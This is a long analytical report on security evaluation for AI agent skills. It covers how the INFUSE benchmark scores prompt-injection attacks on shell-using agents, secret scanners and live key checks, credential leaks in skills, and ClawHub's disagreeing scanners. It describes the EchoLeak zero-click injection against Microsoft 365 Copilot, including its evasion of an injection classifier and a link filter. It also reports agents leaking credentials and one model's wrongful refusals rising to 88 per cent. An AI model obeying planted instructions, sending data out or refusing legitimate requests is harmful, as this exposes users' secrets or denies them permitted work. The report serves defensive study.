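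Runtime evidence also covers only the runs that were recorded. The script in the 0DIN repository skipped the dangerous step if the DNS record was empty, but still printed the same reassuring message. A sandbox test run while the record was empty would have looked clean. The path to the shell would still have been in the script, which is a good reason to keep a static finding open after one uneventful run. VIPER-MCP uses both kinds of evidence, starting with static analysis to select which functions to monitor at runtime.

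### How INFUSE judges recorded runs

Even with a complete recording, people and programs can disagree about whether an attack succeeded. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues measured this on a large scale in *INFUSE* (October 2026). They placed hostile instructions in files, settings, archives and program output, and had agents based on 19 language models carry out 40 ordinary computing tasks in isolated containers. The 56 attacks included stealing keys, granting extra privileges and installing harmful packages. The agents could act only by issuing shell commands, so a successful attack usually meant that an agent ran a command its user had never authorised.

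INFUSE judges each run in two ways. Before the container is shut down, fixed checks look for traces of the attack, such as a changed password file or a request to the attacker's address. An LLM judge, GPT-4o-mini, then reads the recorded run and decides whether the hostile instruction influenced the agent's actions. An agent that only notices or quotes the instruction doesn't count as compromised.

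Averaged over the 19 models without added defences, the judge counted 19.6 per cent of attacks as successful and the fixed checks counted 15.4 per cent. The whole collection, including runs with defences, has 41,824 recordings:

| | Judge: compromised | Judge: not compromised |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed checks found traces | 5,206 | 1,022 |
| Fixed checks found no traces | 3,367 | 31,030 |

The two methods disagree on 10.8 per cent of these runs. (The four counts add up to 40,625, which is 1,199 short of the full collection, and the percentage is based on the smaller number.)

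Nguyen and colleagues read 50 of the disagreements. When only the judge reported a compromise, the agent had typically begun to follow the hostile instruction but not completed it. When only the checks reported one, the agent had typically done something that resembled the attack as part of its real task, such as writing a file or contacting a website. So runtime evidence produces the same kind of false alarm as static scanning.

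A model's measured attack success rate can vary considerably with the scoring method. For GPT-5.4, the judge put the rate at 12.6 per cent and the fixed checks at 19.6 per cent. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the figures were 3.2 and 11.4 per cent. Even the lower figure is not evidence that Claude Sonnet 4.6 resists attacks, because a spending limit cut many of its runs short.

To check the judge's reliability, three people labelled 219 runs without seeing any model's verdict. They agreed well with one another (kappa 0.85). GPT-4o-mini agreed less well with their consensus (kappa 0.53) and missed 24 of the 60 runs they considered compromised. A majority vote of three models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.92, with 93 per cent precision and 95 per cent recall.

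Nearly half of the sample came from runs on which the three models had disagreed, so the single judge is probably more accurate on ordinary runs. It is still unreliable for individual cases. When GPT-4o-mini judged 388 runs a second time, it repeated its verdict on only 90.2 per cent of them. The main results come from this judge, which tended to miss compromises in the human-labelled sample, so the 19.6 per cent figure may be too low.

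Any judge that relies on a transcript could also miss an attack like 0DIN's. The transcript would contain a routine error, a routine command and a message that the environment was ready. The reverse shell would appear only in the machine's own records.

A successful attack on one agent may fail on another that uses the same model. INFUSE's main results come from a simple agent program called Mini-SWE-Agent. When Nguyen and colleagues replayed 456 of that program's compromised runs in Claude Code and Codex, with the model, task and attack unchanged, only 102 of the attacks worked again. Some of that drop may be due to chance, because they picked only runs in which the attack had succeeded, and a repeat in Mini-SWE-Agent might have failed too.

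## Data exposure: leaked secrets, outgoing data and one library's review of its alerts

Data can leak without an injection or an attacker's command. A developer may publish a file with a working password in it, or a program may send customer records to the wrong server. Scanners often report both under one heading, but reviewers need different evidence to confirm each. They have to find out whether the password is a real secret and who can read the file, whereas for the records they have to find out where the data went and whether it was supposed to go there.

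A single line of code can both expose a secret and send it out. In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 17,022 skills from the marketplace SkillsMP. Of the 1,371 flaws they found in non-malicious skills, 1,007 were debugging messages that printed a credential. In an ordinary program, such a message usually stays on the user's screen or in a log, but in an agent it enters the model's context like any other tool output. The credential may then reach the company that runs the model, and someone may be able to get it by asking the agent.

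### Key formats and randomness

Many companies issue keys in a recognisable format. Amazon's cloud key identifiers can begin with AKIA, and keys for the e-mail service SendGrid consist of "SG." followed by groups of 22 and 43 permitted characters. A regular expression can find such keys reliably, but it must also detect where a key ends.

Mishra (2026), in *Boundary-Mutation Testing for Pattern-Based Secret Detection*, found that scanners can miss a key because of its last character or the punctuation after it. Mishra generated keys from each scanner's own rules and placed them in different surroundings, such as a quoted setting or a function call. GitHub Autopilot, a scanner that Mishra wrote, missed every SendGrid key ending in a hyphen, because its rule did not treat a hyphen as part of a word. If SendGrid picks the last character at random from 64, the scanner misses one SendGrid key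 in 64. Gitleaks, a widely used scanner, missed six types of key when certain common punctuation marks followed them. Both scanners had passed their own tests, which placed sample keys only where they were easy to match. Mishra's first fix solved the hyphen problem but made two rules miss keys they had previously caught.

Other keys have no distinctive format, so scanners look for strings that seem random. The usual measure is Shannon entropy:

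H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the string made up of a given character, and the sum runs over all the different characters. A string of eight identical letters scores 0 bits per character, and a string of eight different ones scores 3. The word "password" scores 2.75, because only the s repeats, so entropy alone is a poor test for short strings. Scanners therefore combine it with other signs. Xygeni's *Generic API key / token* documents one such detector, which looks for setting names such as "apikey" and then requires the value to have enough entropy.

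A string with high entropy looks random, but it may not be secret. One of GitHub Autopilot's false alarms was a list of the characters allowed in web addresses. No character in the list repeats, so it has the highest entropy possible for its length. Builder's Journal's *The 'Exposed API Secret' My Vulnerability Scanner Found Was a Cloudflare Beacon* (2026) describes a scanner that reported an exposed secret on a website. The string was a token for Cloudflare's visitor statistics, and every visitor's browser receives that token by design. The alert also gave only the site's name, not the exact page, so nobody could act on it. The scanner's developer fixed both faults by recording the full address and excluding known public tokens.

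### How accurate secret scanners are

Mishra compared three scanners on ten types of generated key and on 292,527 lines of real code from four open-source projects. One project was GitHub Autopilot, which contains many sample keys. Its own scanner has a rule to skip the files containing them, so the last column is the fairer comparison.

| Scanner | Key types detected | False alarms, all four projects | False alarms, three outside projects |
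|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub Autopilot | 10 of 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Gitleaks | 8 or 9 of 10 | 61 | 12 |
| TruffleHog | 6 of 10 | 68 | 27 |

Mishra does not rank the scanners on these figures, although they favour Mishra's own tool. Each scanner either caught every sample of a key type or missed every one, so the test amounts to ten observations per scanner, not hundreds. In one comparison, a scanner missed no types while another missed four, but a split that uneven would occur by chance one time in eight. The design also disadvantaged TruffleHog, which looks for related credentials that appear together, because most test files contained only one credential. TruffleHog found no Amazon keys on their own, but found all of them when the matching secret was in the same file.

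The order can also reverse on other code. *Argus* (2025) counted false alarms on ten popular repositories and found 635 from Gitleaks and 370 from TruffleHog. Another scanner, Whispers, produced 131, mainly because it reads fewer kinds of file. A count of false alarms is therefore of little use for judging a scanner without its recall and details of the code it scanned.

Scanners may miss far more in the code that websites send to browsers. A company can add a key while building or configuring a site, so the key never appears in the source code that developers scan. Gorijala (2026), in *Secrets That Survive Everything*, studied about 2,000 web applications from one organisation, 113 of which served working credentials to visitors. Gorijala used Claude Opus 4.7 and manual review to assemble a reference set of 194 secrets from these, then tested nine scanners on it. The best scanner that only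 read the code found 36.6 per cent of the secrets. The best that also examined the running application found 77.8 per cent, with an F1 of 0.818, which implies a precision of about 86 per cent. All nine missed the same 27 secrets.

Some of the difference comes from encrypted settings. The application contains both the encrypted password and the key that decrypts it, so anyone who runs the page can obtain the password, even though it never appears in the file as readable text. Gorijala, who wrote the paper and developed the tool, acknowledges a conflict of interest. The organisation relied heavily on Microsoft's cloud services, so the figures may not apply to other organisations.

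Published results for trained detectors need similar caution. *From Data Leak to Secret Misses* (2026) found that SecretBench, a collection often used to train and test such detectors, contains duplicates, so a detector can score well by recognising examples from its training data.

### Live checks and the 12 working credentials

A live check tests whether a key still works by contacting the company that issued it. *Keys on Doormats* (2026), a study of credentials on websites, shows the usual method. TruffleHog first finds strings in a known format. For selected services, it then sends the provider a harmless request, such as one for the account's own profile on GitHub. The credential counts as valid if the provider returns a success code. The researchers read the source code of each check beforehand to make sure that it changed nothing, and they did not inspect or store the returned data.

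Holzbauer and colleagues used live checks where they could on the 238,180 skills described earlier, and found 12 working credentials. Most gave access to paid AI services, including NVIDIA's and ElevenLabs', where a thief could run up charges for the owner. Others opened databases. (The breakdown by service adds up to 14, which the paper does not explain.)

That is about one working credential for every 20,000 skills. Holzbauer attributes the low rate to most skills being on GitHub, where developers know that strangers can read their code. This is plausible but probably incomplete. In their much smaller sample, Chen and colleagues found 107 skills with hard-coded credentials, or 0.6 per cent, which is more than a hundred times Holzbauer's rate. The two studies drew on different marketplaces, and Chen's reviewers confirmed that a credential was exposed, while Holzbauer's team counted only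 those that worked when tested. The 12 working credentials are best read as a minimum, because a scan has to find a key before anyone can test it and not every provider offers a safe test.

Radware's *The New .env* shows that pattern matches can far outnumber working keys. Nakibly and Babo, who also ran the GitHub study of hidden text, searched about 100,000 files of standing instructions for coding agents.

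| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Files with at least one pattern match | 24,441 |
| Real credentials for outside services, after review by Claude Haiku and then by people | about 100 |
| Weaker credentials, such as test passwords | about 300 |
| Share of definitively testable keys that still worked | 60% |

Claude Haiku decided which files the reviewers read in full. The researchers sampled 120 of the files it dismissed and found no real secrets. They conclude that the model effectively never dismisses a file containing one, but the sample is too small to support that. By their own estimate, the error rate could be as high as 3 per cent. At that rate, about 700 of the roughly 24,000 dismissed files would contain real secrets, more than the review found. The true number is probably much lower.

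A successful live check proves that the provider accepted the credential at that moment. This usually confirms that the string is a real credential, but not that it was ever secret. For example, a working Cloudflare statistics token is public by design. Gorijala did not count 249 such public identifiers as secrets, though some of them could help an attacker who already had the matching password. A success code also does not show everything the key can do, which may range from reading one public list to deleting a database.

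A live check also does not show whether anyone has misused the key. GitGuardian, a company that sells secret scanning, published a much-quoted count of 23.8 million secrets in public GitHub commits made during 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) notes that detecting these secrets does not establish that they worked or that an attacker used them. The provider's access records would be the best evidence of misuse, but even those can be hard to read when a thief makes the same kinds of request as the owner.

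A failed check is also ambiguous. The owner may have cancelled the key last week, after months in which anyone could have used it. The check itself may have failed because of a network fault or because the service needs a second value, such as an account name.

Despite this uncertainty, the owner of an exposed key has to cancel it and issue a new one. Deleting the key from the file isn't enough, because copies survive. After developers removed credentials from 107 original repositories, Chen and colleagues still found them in more than 50 independent copies.

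### What the Scientific Agent Skills scan found

Rules for outgoing data flag code that both reads data and sends it. SEC202, which 777genius documents for scripts that run automatically in coding agents, raises an alert only if a single line contains both a secret and a command that sends data. 777genius reasonably expects few false alarms. But ordinary programs often read a key in one place and use it in another, so the rule will miss many transfers. Applying it to the whole program would catch more of them, but would also flag nearly every program that logs in to an online service.

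The maintainers of one public library have documented the results of using the wider kind of rule. *Scientific Agent Skills* (Kassis, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes the library's 163 skills, which guide AI agents through research tasks, from genomics to clinical reports. K-Dense (2026), the company behind the library, announced in April that it had begun scanning the skills and publishing the results. The 24 August report, made by Cisco's scanner with Claude Opus 5, lists 988 findings: 34 critical, 9 high, 241 medium, 703 low and 1 informational. The scanner nevertheless rated 147 of the 163 skills safe.

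Of the 988 findings, 449 came from comparing skills with one another. Such comparisons are sound in principle, because a skill that reads private files and a skill that sends data could together leak what neither would leak alone. However, Zha and colleagues had to run their tool chains to confirm them, whereas Cisco's most frequent cross-skill rule checks only whether skills' descriptions seem to complement each other.

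Kassis and colleagues report that this rule responds to shared function words, the small grammatical words that appear in almost any description. It flagged 301 pairs of skills. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average similarity in wording was 0.020 for these pairs and 0.013 for the rest. The rule flagged none of the library's 20 most similar pairs. Its reliance on function words is better evidence against it than the similarity scores, which don't prove the rule wrong because skills can complement each other without similar descriptions. Another cross-skill finding includes nearly every skill that reads data in one possible chain.

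Comparing skills in pairs also makes the total number of alerts hard to interpret. A library of 163 skills contains 13,203 possible pairs, and doubling the library would roughly quadruple that number. The number of alerts could therefore rise steeply without any skill becoming more dangerous.

### A skill that uses its own key

Three rules produced 28 of the 34 critical findings, and all three fire when a skill both reads an environment variable and contacts the network. A skill that searches a scientific database with the user's key has to do both. Eleven skills had at least one critical finding, and eight of those named a variable for a key, token or similar credential in their header.

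The maintainers' triage notes call this a systematic false positive because the skill reads its own API key and calls its own service, as document-screener does. The notes cover an earlier scan, from 27 July, which produced 817 findings on 154 skills. Verification confirmed none of its 33 critical findings. Many of the August findings are probably the same alerts again, but the maintainers had not triaged the new report when they released that version of the library. The new report's 34 critical findings are therefore unconfirmed, even if the harmless explanation is likely.

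One alert about outgoing data was real, according to the notes, which record the problem as already fixed. It came from a fourth rule that also has "exfiltration" in its name. Kassis and colleagues do not describe the flaw. Since no critical finding from July survived, it presumably had a lower rating or the maintainers had fixed it before that scan. Because of this one case, they rightly keep the whole rule out of their list of systematic false alarms. A reviewer who had seen the same harmless explanation dozens of times could easily have dismissed every alert with "exfiltration" in its name, including this one.

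The maintainers reviewed alerts about their own library, so they had an interest in finding the alerts harmless. But they published the scanner's output, offer a way to contest findings, and ask users to check alerts against the skill itself. Outsiders can therefore repeat the review, which they can't do when a registry publishes only a verdict.

### Destination, purpose and disclosure

Programs that steal secrets also read environment variables and contact the network, so it isn't safe to switch the three rules off. Cisco's scanner project includes a test skill that poses as a diagnostic tool while it collects every environment variable whose name suggests a secret, encodes the values and sends them to an outside server. Tessl, a registry for skills, displays a security report on this skill. The table compares the test skill with a typical database skill and with an imaginary case from K-Dense's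 *Security in the Science Agent Era*, a guide to reviewing skills.

| | Database skill | Cisco's test skill | K-Dense's imaginary report writer |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it sends | The user's key for the database | Any secret it can find | A patient identifier |
| Destination | The database's own server | An unrelated server | A dashboard run by the skill's author |
| Purpose | Logging in | Theft | Usage statistics |
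| Disclosure | The header names the key | A false description | A passing mention of "telemetry" |

Where the data goes is usually the quickest thing to check. K-Dense advises reviewers to list every server a skill contacts and compare each with what the skill plausibly needs. A program could do part of this by checking whether a key is sent to one of its provider's official addresses. But a script may choose the address only when it runs, and an unencrypted connection can expose a key even on its way to the right server.

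AI agents also struggle to judge where it is safe to send data. *CredLeakBench* (2026) tested whether agents would hand over credentials in deceptive situations. When the user explicitly asked them to log in, the models leaked sensitive information in 19.9 to 76.7 per cent of cases, and unencrypted connections caused the most leaks for nearly every model. When agents acted on their own, they leaked less but refused many legitimate requests. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31.2 to 1.8 per cent, but its rate of wrongful refusals rose from 6.6 to 88.3 per cent, so the drop in leaks does not show that it could tell safe destinations from unsafe ones.

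Mondoo, a security company, published a scan of a skill for LaunchDarkly, a service that developers use to turn software features on and off. The scan flags the skill for reading variables such as `LAUNCHDARKLY_API_KEY`, but the skill's purpose explains why it needs them. The scan raised the severity to high because a fixed rule and a language model had both flagged the behaviour, which is weak corroboration when the behaviour is expected. The finding that the skill also tells the agent to look for keys in Claude's configuration file deserves more attention, because that file may hold credentials for other services. A reviewer would want to check whether the skill takes only LaunchDarkly's key from it.

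Disclosure matters because users can only agree to a transfer they know about. Chen and colleagues define a credential leak as a credential reaching a recipient or channel that the skill neither declares nor needs for its stated function. Under this definition, the test skill leaks credentials and the database skill does not. A transfer must be both undeclared and unnecessary to count as a leak, so a skill could avoid the label by declaring an unnecessary transfer in a sentence that few users will read. A hospital using K-Dense's report writer, for example, would not know from the word "telemetry" that patient identifiers were being sent outside the hospital.

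Chen's team needed several kinds of evidence to apply the definition. A keyword search flagged 8,679 of the 17,022 skills. Checking the surrounding text and code reduced these to 3,156, and running them in a sandbox with mock credentials reduced them to 1,427. Three reviewers then compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do, and confirmed 520, or 6 per cent of the keyword matches. Of these, 437 were careless and 83 were malicious. In 76.3 per cent of cases, neither the description nor the code alone was enough to reveal the problem.

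### EchoLeak: a route out of Microsoft 365 Copilot

An assistant can also expose data that no secret scanner would recognise, such as a contract or a private e-mail. In June 2025, Aim Security's research team, Aim Labs, disclosed a flaw of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a person's work e-mail and files. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak, and its identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

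The EchoLeak attack began with an outsider's e-mail containing instructions for Copilot, which could later retrieve the e-mail along with private material while answering a question. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended form of a familiar attack, in which injected text makes the model put private data in a web address that belongs to the attacker. Any request for that address delivers the data. The familiar version requires the user to click a link, but SecurityWeek's *'EchoLeak' AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that EchoLeak required no action from the user. *EchoLeak*, a later case study by Reddy and Gujral, reports that the attack also got past Microsoft's classifier for injected instructions and a filter that removed links.

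Willison attributes such attacks to the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. These three conditions are a good test of whether a leak is possible, but many useful office assistants meet them all. Like the rule that looks for a key and a network call, the test identifies systems to examine but does not show that any of them leaks.

For EchoLeak, that evidence came from both the discoverer and the vendor. Aim's researchers found a working route and reported it to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft completed the fix in May, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*. Microsoft confirmed in its advisory that the flaw allowed an attacker "to disclose information over a network", as quoted in The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*. The GCVE database's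 public record lists Microsoft 365 Copilot as the affected product and links to Aim's report. Microsoft had no obvious reason to exaggerate a flaw in its own product, so its confirmation is strong evidence that the route existed.

Nobody has reported an attacker using it. The Hacker News found no evidence of malicious exploitation, and Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users to the first-ever "zero-click" AI* reports Microsoft's statement that attackers did not access user data. Outsiders cannot check that statement because Microsoft runs the service and holds its records, but no better evidence is public.

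A triage record should list EchoLeak as a confirmed vulnerability with no known victims, although some descriptions make it sound like a theft. Reddy and Gujral call it a "real-world" exploit in their subtitle, meaning a working attack on a deployed product, and OWASP's agentic list also describes the leak as having happened. The severity score of 9.3 out of 10 measures how much damage the flaw could have done.

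## Skill registries where several scanners disagree

Microsoft could confirm EchoLeak because it runs the affected service. ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw's skills, receives thousands of submissions a day from strangers, and most of its evidence about these skills comes from scanners. It runs several scanners on each skill, but they seldom flag the same skills.

### How ClawHub reaches a verdict

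In February 2026, OpenClaw announced that ClawHub would check every skill with VirusTotal, a service that collects the results of many antivirus engines. ClawHub packs each skill into one archive and uses its hash to check whether VirusTotal has already analysed an identical archive. If it has, ClawHub uses the stored result; otherwise it uploads the archive for a new scan. At the time, ClawHub approved skills rated benign, put a warning on suspicious ones and blocked malicious ones. OpenClaw acknowledged that a skill triggers no virus signature when it asks an agent in ordinary language to do something harmful.

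By June the process had more steps. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub's own static rules, VirusTotal and NVIDIA's SkillSpector each examine a new version of a skill. ClawScan, an agent based on OpenAI's Codex, then receives all three results along with the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history, and rates the skill clean, suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector's findings are advisory and cannot block a skill by themselves. In one case SkillSpector produced 173 findings, and ClawScan still rated the skill suspicious rather than malicious.

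Koc, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *ClawHub Security Signals*, describe what each scanner examines.

| Scanner | Main evidence | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Static rules | Dangerous code patterns, exposed secrets, suspicious download sources | What the code is for, and whether the user has been told |
| VirusTotal | Bundled files and the reputation of web addresses | Harmful intentions in ordinary language, excessive permissions |
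| SkillSpector | Instructions, declared capabilities and metadata | Behaviour when the skill runs, known malware in bundled files |

The set of scanners keeps changing. In June, OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, a guide for people who install skills, still listed VirusTotal as part of each audit. By late November, OpenClaw had dropped it from the guide and added Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard. An individual scanner may also change. In data from March, Holzbauer found that VirusTotal had flagged 36.2 per cent of the ClawHub skills it had scanned, but by the end of May the figure was about 8 per cent. Neither study explains the drop. One possible reason is that VirusTotal's service for ClawHub originally included Code Insight, a language-model analysis, whereas Koc and colleagues describe only antivirus engines and reputation services.

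### Three scanners on 67,453 skills

Koc and colleagues compared the scanners' results for the latest versions of 67,453 public skills as of 31 May 2026. They counted a skill as flagged if a scanner rated it suspicious or malicious. SkillSpector flagged 32,856 skills (48.7 per cent), VirusTotal 5,225 (7.7 per cent) and the static rules 4,434 (6.6 per cent).

At least one scanner flagged 35,600 skills, more than half of the total. For 81.9 per cent of these, only one scanner raised a flag. All three scanners flagged 468 skills, or 0.69 per cent of the collection.

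The 81.9 per cent figure is high largely because SkillSpector flags so many skills. It flagged 26,527 of the 29,153 skills that had a single flag. SkillSpector also flagged 63 per cent of the skills that VirusTotal flagged, which makes VirusTotal's flags look much less isolated, but a good part of that overlap would occur by chance because SkillSpector flags nearly half of all skills.

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was between 0.045 and 0.082 for the three pairs of scanners. The third and fifth columns of the table are calculated from the published counts. The fifth gives the kappa each pair would have reached if the scanner that flagged more skills had flagged every skill that the other one did.

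| Pair | Skills both flagged | Expected by chance | Kappa | Highest possible kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal and static rules | 586 | 343 | 0.054 | 0.91 |
| VirusTotal and SkillSpector | 3,286 | 2,545 | 0.045 | 0.16 |
| Static rules and SkillSpector | 3,511 | 2,160 | 0.082 | 0.14 |

SkillSpector flags half the registry, so it cannot agree closely with a scanner that flags a fifteenth of it. The low kappa values for its two pairs are therefore mostly evidence of different thresholds. VirusTotal and the static rules flag similar numbers of skills and could have agreed almost perfectly, so their kappa of 0.054 is much better evidence that they detect different things. Still, every pair overlapped more than chance would predict, and all three scanners flagged the same skill nearly three times as often as they would have if their results were unrelated.

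### What the scanners' specialities explain

Koc and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different evidence each tool examines rather than to a fault in any tool. They work for OpenClaw and NVIDIA, which make two of the tools, so they have a stake in that explanation, but their data partly support it.

| ClawScan's verdict | Skills | Flagged by VirusTotal | Flagged by static rules | Flagged by SkillSpector | Flagged by none |
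|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 41,743 | 4.4% | 3.2% | 32.7% | 63.4% |
| Suspicious | 25,504 | 12.7% | 12.0% | 75.3% | 20.9% |
| Malicious | 206 | 72.8% | 12.6% | 6.8% | 24.3% |

SkillSpector is the main source of flags on suspicious skills, and VirusTotal is the main source on malicious ones. We would expect roughly this pattern if most malicious verdicts involve known malware in bundled files, while most suspicious verdicts involve broad permissions or poor disclosure. For example, a Roku remote control by a known OpenClaw maintainer is a genuine tool, but ClawScan rated it suspicious because it can also take commands through Telegram and a local channel without clear access control.

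A skill can also receive both a clean verdict and a very high SkillSpector score. One such skill uses a desktop application's login session to copy a user's meeting notes to local files. SkillSpector gave it 100 because it handles private data using that application's access. ClawScan accepted it because the skill discloses what it does.

Specialisation is a less convincing explanation for SkillSpector's results on malicious skills, where it flagged only 14 of the 206 (6.8 per cent). When Yang and colleagues tested SkillSpector on 886 malicious skills, it caught 52 per cent with its rules alone and more with a language model. Different skills and criteria could account for some of the gap, but missing scans may account for more. Koc and colleagues count a missing, outdated or failed scan as "not positive", and 1,247 skills in their data have no usable SkillSpector result, enough to include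 all 192 malicious skills it did not flag. They also note that SkillSpector gave no resolved result for most of the malicious skills. If ClawHub blocked many of these before SkillSpector finished scanning them, the 6.8 per cent would be a poor measure of how well SkillSpector detects malicious skills. Publishing the number of completed scans for each verdict would show how much of the gap comes from missing scans.

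For 50 of the 206 malicious verdicts, no scanner had raised a flag, and ClawScan relied on the skill's origin, metadata and moderation history. A malicious verdict also does not always mean that the skill attacks the person who installs it. ClawScan gave this verdict to a browser automation skill that openly promotes getting past CAPTCHAs and bot detection. A registry can reasonably refuse to distribute such a tool, but a malware researcher might not count it as malware.

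### Alerts in the three categories

SkillSpector most often raised alerts about permissions, flagging 9,641 skills that seemed to ask for more access than they needed. The alerts closest to prompt injection, unsafe command execution and data exposure were less common. In the table, "tool poisoning" means manipulative text in a tool's description, which an agent may follow as an instruction. Each percentage is the share of all clean or all suspicious skills that had the alert.

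| SkillSpector alert | Nearest working label | Clean skills | Suspicious skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool poisoning | Prompt injection | 1,621 (3.9%) | 3,462 (13.6%) |
| Dangerous code execution | Unsafe command execution | 302 (0.7%) | 1,327 (5.2%) |
| Data exfiltration | Data exposure | 1,196 (2.9%) | 996 (3.9%) |

Koc and colleagues observe that data exfiltration alerts were more common among clean skills than among suspicious ones, while code execution alerts were more common among suspicious skills. This is true of the counts, but there are far more clean skills than suspicious ones. As a proportion, data exfiltration alerts were slightly more frequent among suspicious skills.

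Of the skills with a code execution alert, 81 per cent had a suspicious verdict, compared with 45 per cent of those with a data exfiltration alert and 38 per cent of all skills. The data exfiltration alert therefore hardly helps a reviewer decide what to open first. A plausible reason is that sending data somewhere is often the purpose of a skill. An e-mail summariser, for example, has to deliver its summary, which does no harm if the user chose the destination.

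ClawScan reads SkillSpector's findings before it produces a verdict, and both scanners use a language model. The 81 per cent may therefore partly reflect the weight ClawScan gives to alerts about code execution rather than how often those alerts are right.

The static rules produced 1,428 alerts for dangerous execution and 451 for code that a program assembles while running and then executes. For data exposure, they raised 1,298 alerts about reading credentials from the environment, 1,219 about secrets written into files and 181 about possible exfiltration. They reported prompt injection in only 433 skills. In a broader keyword search, about four fifths of all the skills mentioned sensitive data or operations that could send it out, so a rule based on those keywords alone would flag most of the registry.

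Yang and colleagues analysed 2,790 findings on skills that scanners had blocked by mistake to learn what caused the false alerts. The most common cause was access to credentials or local data, followed by code that seemed exploitable, with 522 findings. Of those 522, 54 per cent involved code that handled only local input, 45 per cent involved harmless text or code that the scanner had misclassified as a dangerous operation, and about 1 per cent involved input that an attacker could control. Of the 284 findings about text that resembled an instruction, 45 per cent involved instructions that served the skill's own task, such as moving on to the next phase without asking the user.

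Scanners had also blocked harmless skills because they could not examine them properly, accounting for 175 of the 2,790 findings. One rule in Cisco's scanner rates incomplete analysis as high severity. Treating an unread file as dangerous is as much an error as treating it as clean, though a registry may still prefer to keep the skill out until someone can read it. OpenClaw does this with compiled Python files. ClawHub rejects skills that contain them before AI-Infra-Guard runs, because that scanner's current version cannot inspect them.

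### What two human reviewers decided

Koc and colleagues compared scanners with one another and with a verdict that GPT-5.5 produced in nearly every case. They say this verdict is not a human judgement, so their data cannot show which scanner was right. Xiong and Zhang addressed that question three months later. Their three scanners were VirusTotal, static analysis and an "LLM scanner", which they do not identify further. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 ClawHub skills for which all three gave a usable result.

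The audit used the pool of 276 skills with exact archived copies. At least one scanner had flagged 122 of them, and none had flagged the other 154. Xiong and Zhang sampled 80 of the flagged skills and 100 of the unflagged ones, including at least one for every combination of scanners. They then weighted each sampled skill by the number of skills it represented in the pool.

The two reviewers, who could not see the scanners' results, flagged any definite concern that warranted human review, malicious or not. The table gives the rates for the whole pool, with 95 per cent intervals in brackets. Sensitivity is recall, and specificity is one minus the false positive rate.

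| Scanner | Precision | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner | 67.4% (56.1–78.2) | 61.1% (52.9–70.2) | 81.3% (76.1–86.7) |
| Static analysis | 74.8% (57.3–91.9) | 21.7% (16.5–27.3) | 95.4% (92.0–98.6) |
| VirusTotal | 50.7% (38.9–62.6) | 25.1% (19.4–31.1) | 84.5% (81.0–87.7) |

The audit's precision intervals for the LLM scanner and static analysis overlap too much to rank the two on precision. The LLM scanner was clearly more sensitive, finding well over twice as many of the cases that concerned the reviewers as either of the other scanners did.

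These precision figures should also be compared with the rate for skills picked from the pool at random. The published rates imply that the reviewers would have flagged about 107 of the 276 skills, or 39 per cent. VirusTotal's flags improve on that only modestly, though the reviewers also flagged problems of privacy, money and disclosure, which antivirus engines are not built to find.

A clean result from all three scanners was not good evidence that a skill needed no review. After weighting, 24.16 per cent of the skills that no scanner had flagged deserved a flag in the reviewers' judgement. That is about 37 of the 154 unflagged skills in the pool, or roughly a third of everything the reviewers considered worth checking.

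This percentage is not a reliable estimate for the 37,842 unflagged skills in the wider registry. The pool includes only skills whose latest version matched an archive from March, so nobody had updated them for about three months. It also makes up less than 0.5 per cent of the skills that all three scanners had covered. Xiong and Zhang do not report how often the two reviewers initially disagreed, and stricter or more lenient reviewers might have produced quite different rates.

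The audit also shows that comparing only the number of flags is misleading. The LLM scanner flagged about 97 skills in the pool, close to the reviewers' 107, but the two sets had only 65 skills in common.

### Why a majority vote does not settle it

One way to handle the disagreement is to flag a skill when at least two of the three scanners flag it. Xiong and Zhang reject this rule without testing it, but their published rates allow a rough estimate of the results. The table shows the estimates for the pool of 276 skills.

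| Rule | Real concerns found, of about 107 | False alarms, of about 169 harmless skills |
|---|---|---|
| LLM scanner alone | 65 | 32 |
| Static analysis alone | 23 | 8 |
| VirusTotal alone | 27 | 26 |
| Any of the three | 70 | 52 |
| At least two of the three | between 23 and 46 | between 7 and 13 |

The last row is a range because Xiong and Zhang do not publish the reviewers' labels for each combination of scanners. Together, the three scanners made 115 or 116 correct flags on about 70 skills. After counting one flag for each skill, at most 46 remain to serve as a second vote. A majority vote would therefore find at most 43 per cent of the real concerns, compared with 61 per cent for the LLM scanner alone, though it would raise fewer false alarms.

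Flagging every skill that any scanner flags would not help much either. It would find about five more real concerns than the LLM scanner alone, but it would also raise about 20 more false alarms.

Voting does even worse on the skills that ClawScan labelled malicious. In the data from Koc and colleagues, the three scanners raised 190 flags on 156 of these 206 skills, so at most 34 skills had two or more flags. A majority rule would have missed at least 172 of the 206. It would also have flagged 6,447 skills across the registry, nearly all of which ClawScan rated clean or merely suspicious.

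Majority voting works when the scanners check for the same thing, each is right more often than not, and their errors are largely independent. ClawHub's scanners don't meet the first condition because they examine different things. If a bundled file is a known password stealer, VirusTotal may be the only tool able to recognise it, and clean results from two tools that examine something else are no reason to doubt VirusTotal's detection. Two scanners may also share a keyword list, in which case their errors would not be independent.

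Koc and colleagues suggest weighting each scanner by its estimated reliability. That would be better than equal votes, but one weight per scanner is too crude, because VirusTotal should get much more weight on bundled programs than on privacy. Estimating such weights well requires human labels for each kind of problem. Koc and colleagues say the natural next step is to have people label a sample with extra cases where the scanners disagree.

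### Five scanners and the surrounding project

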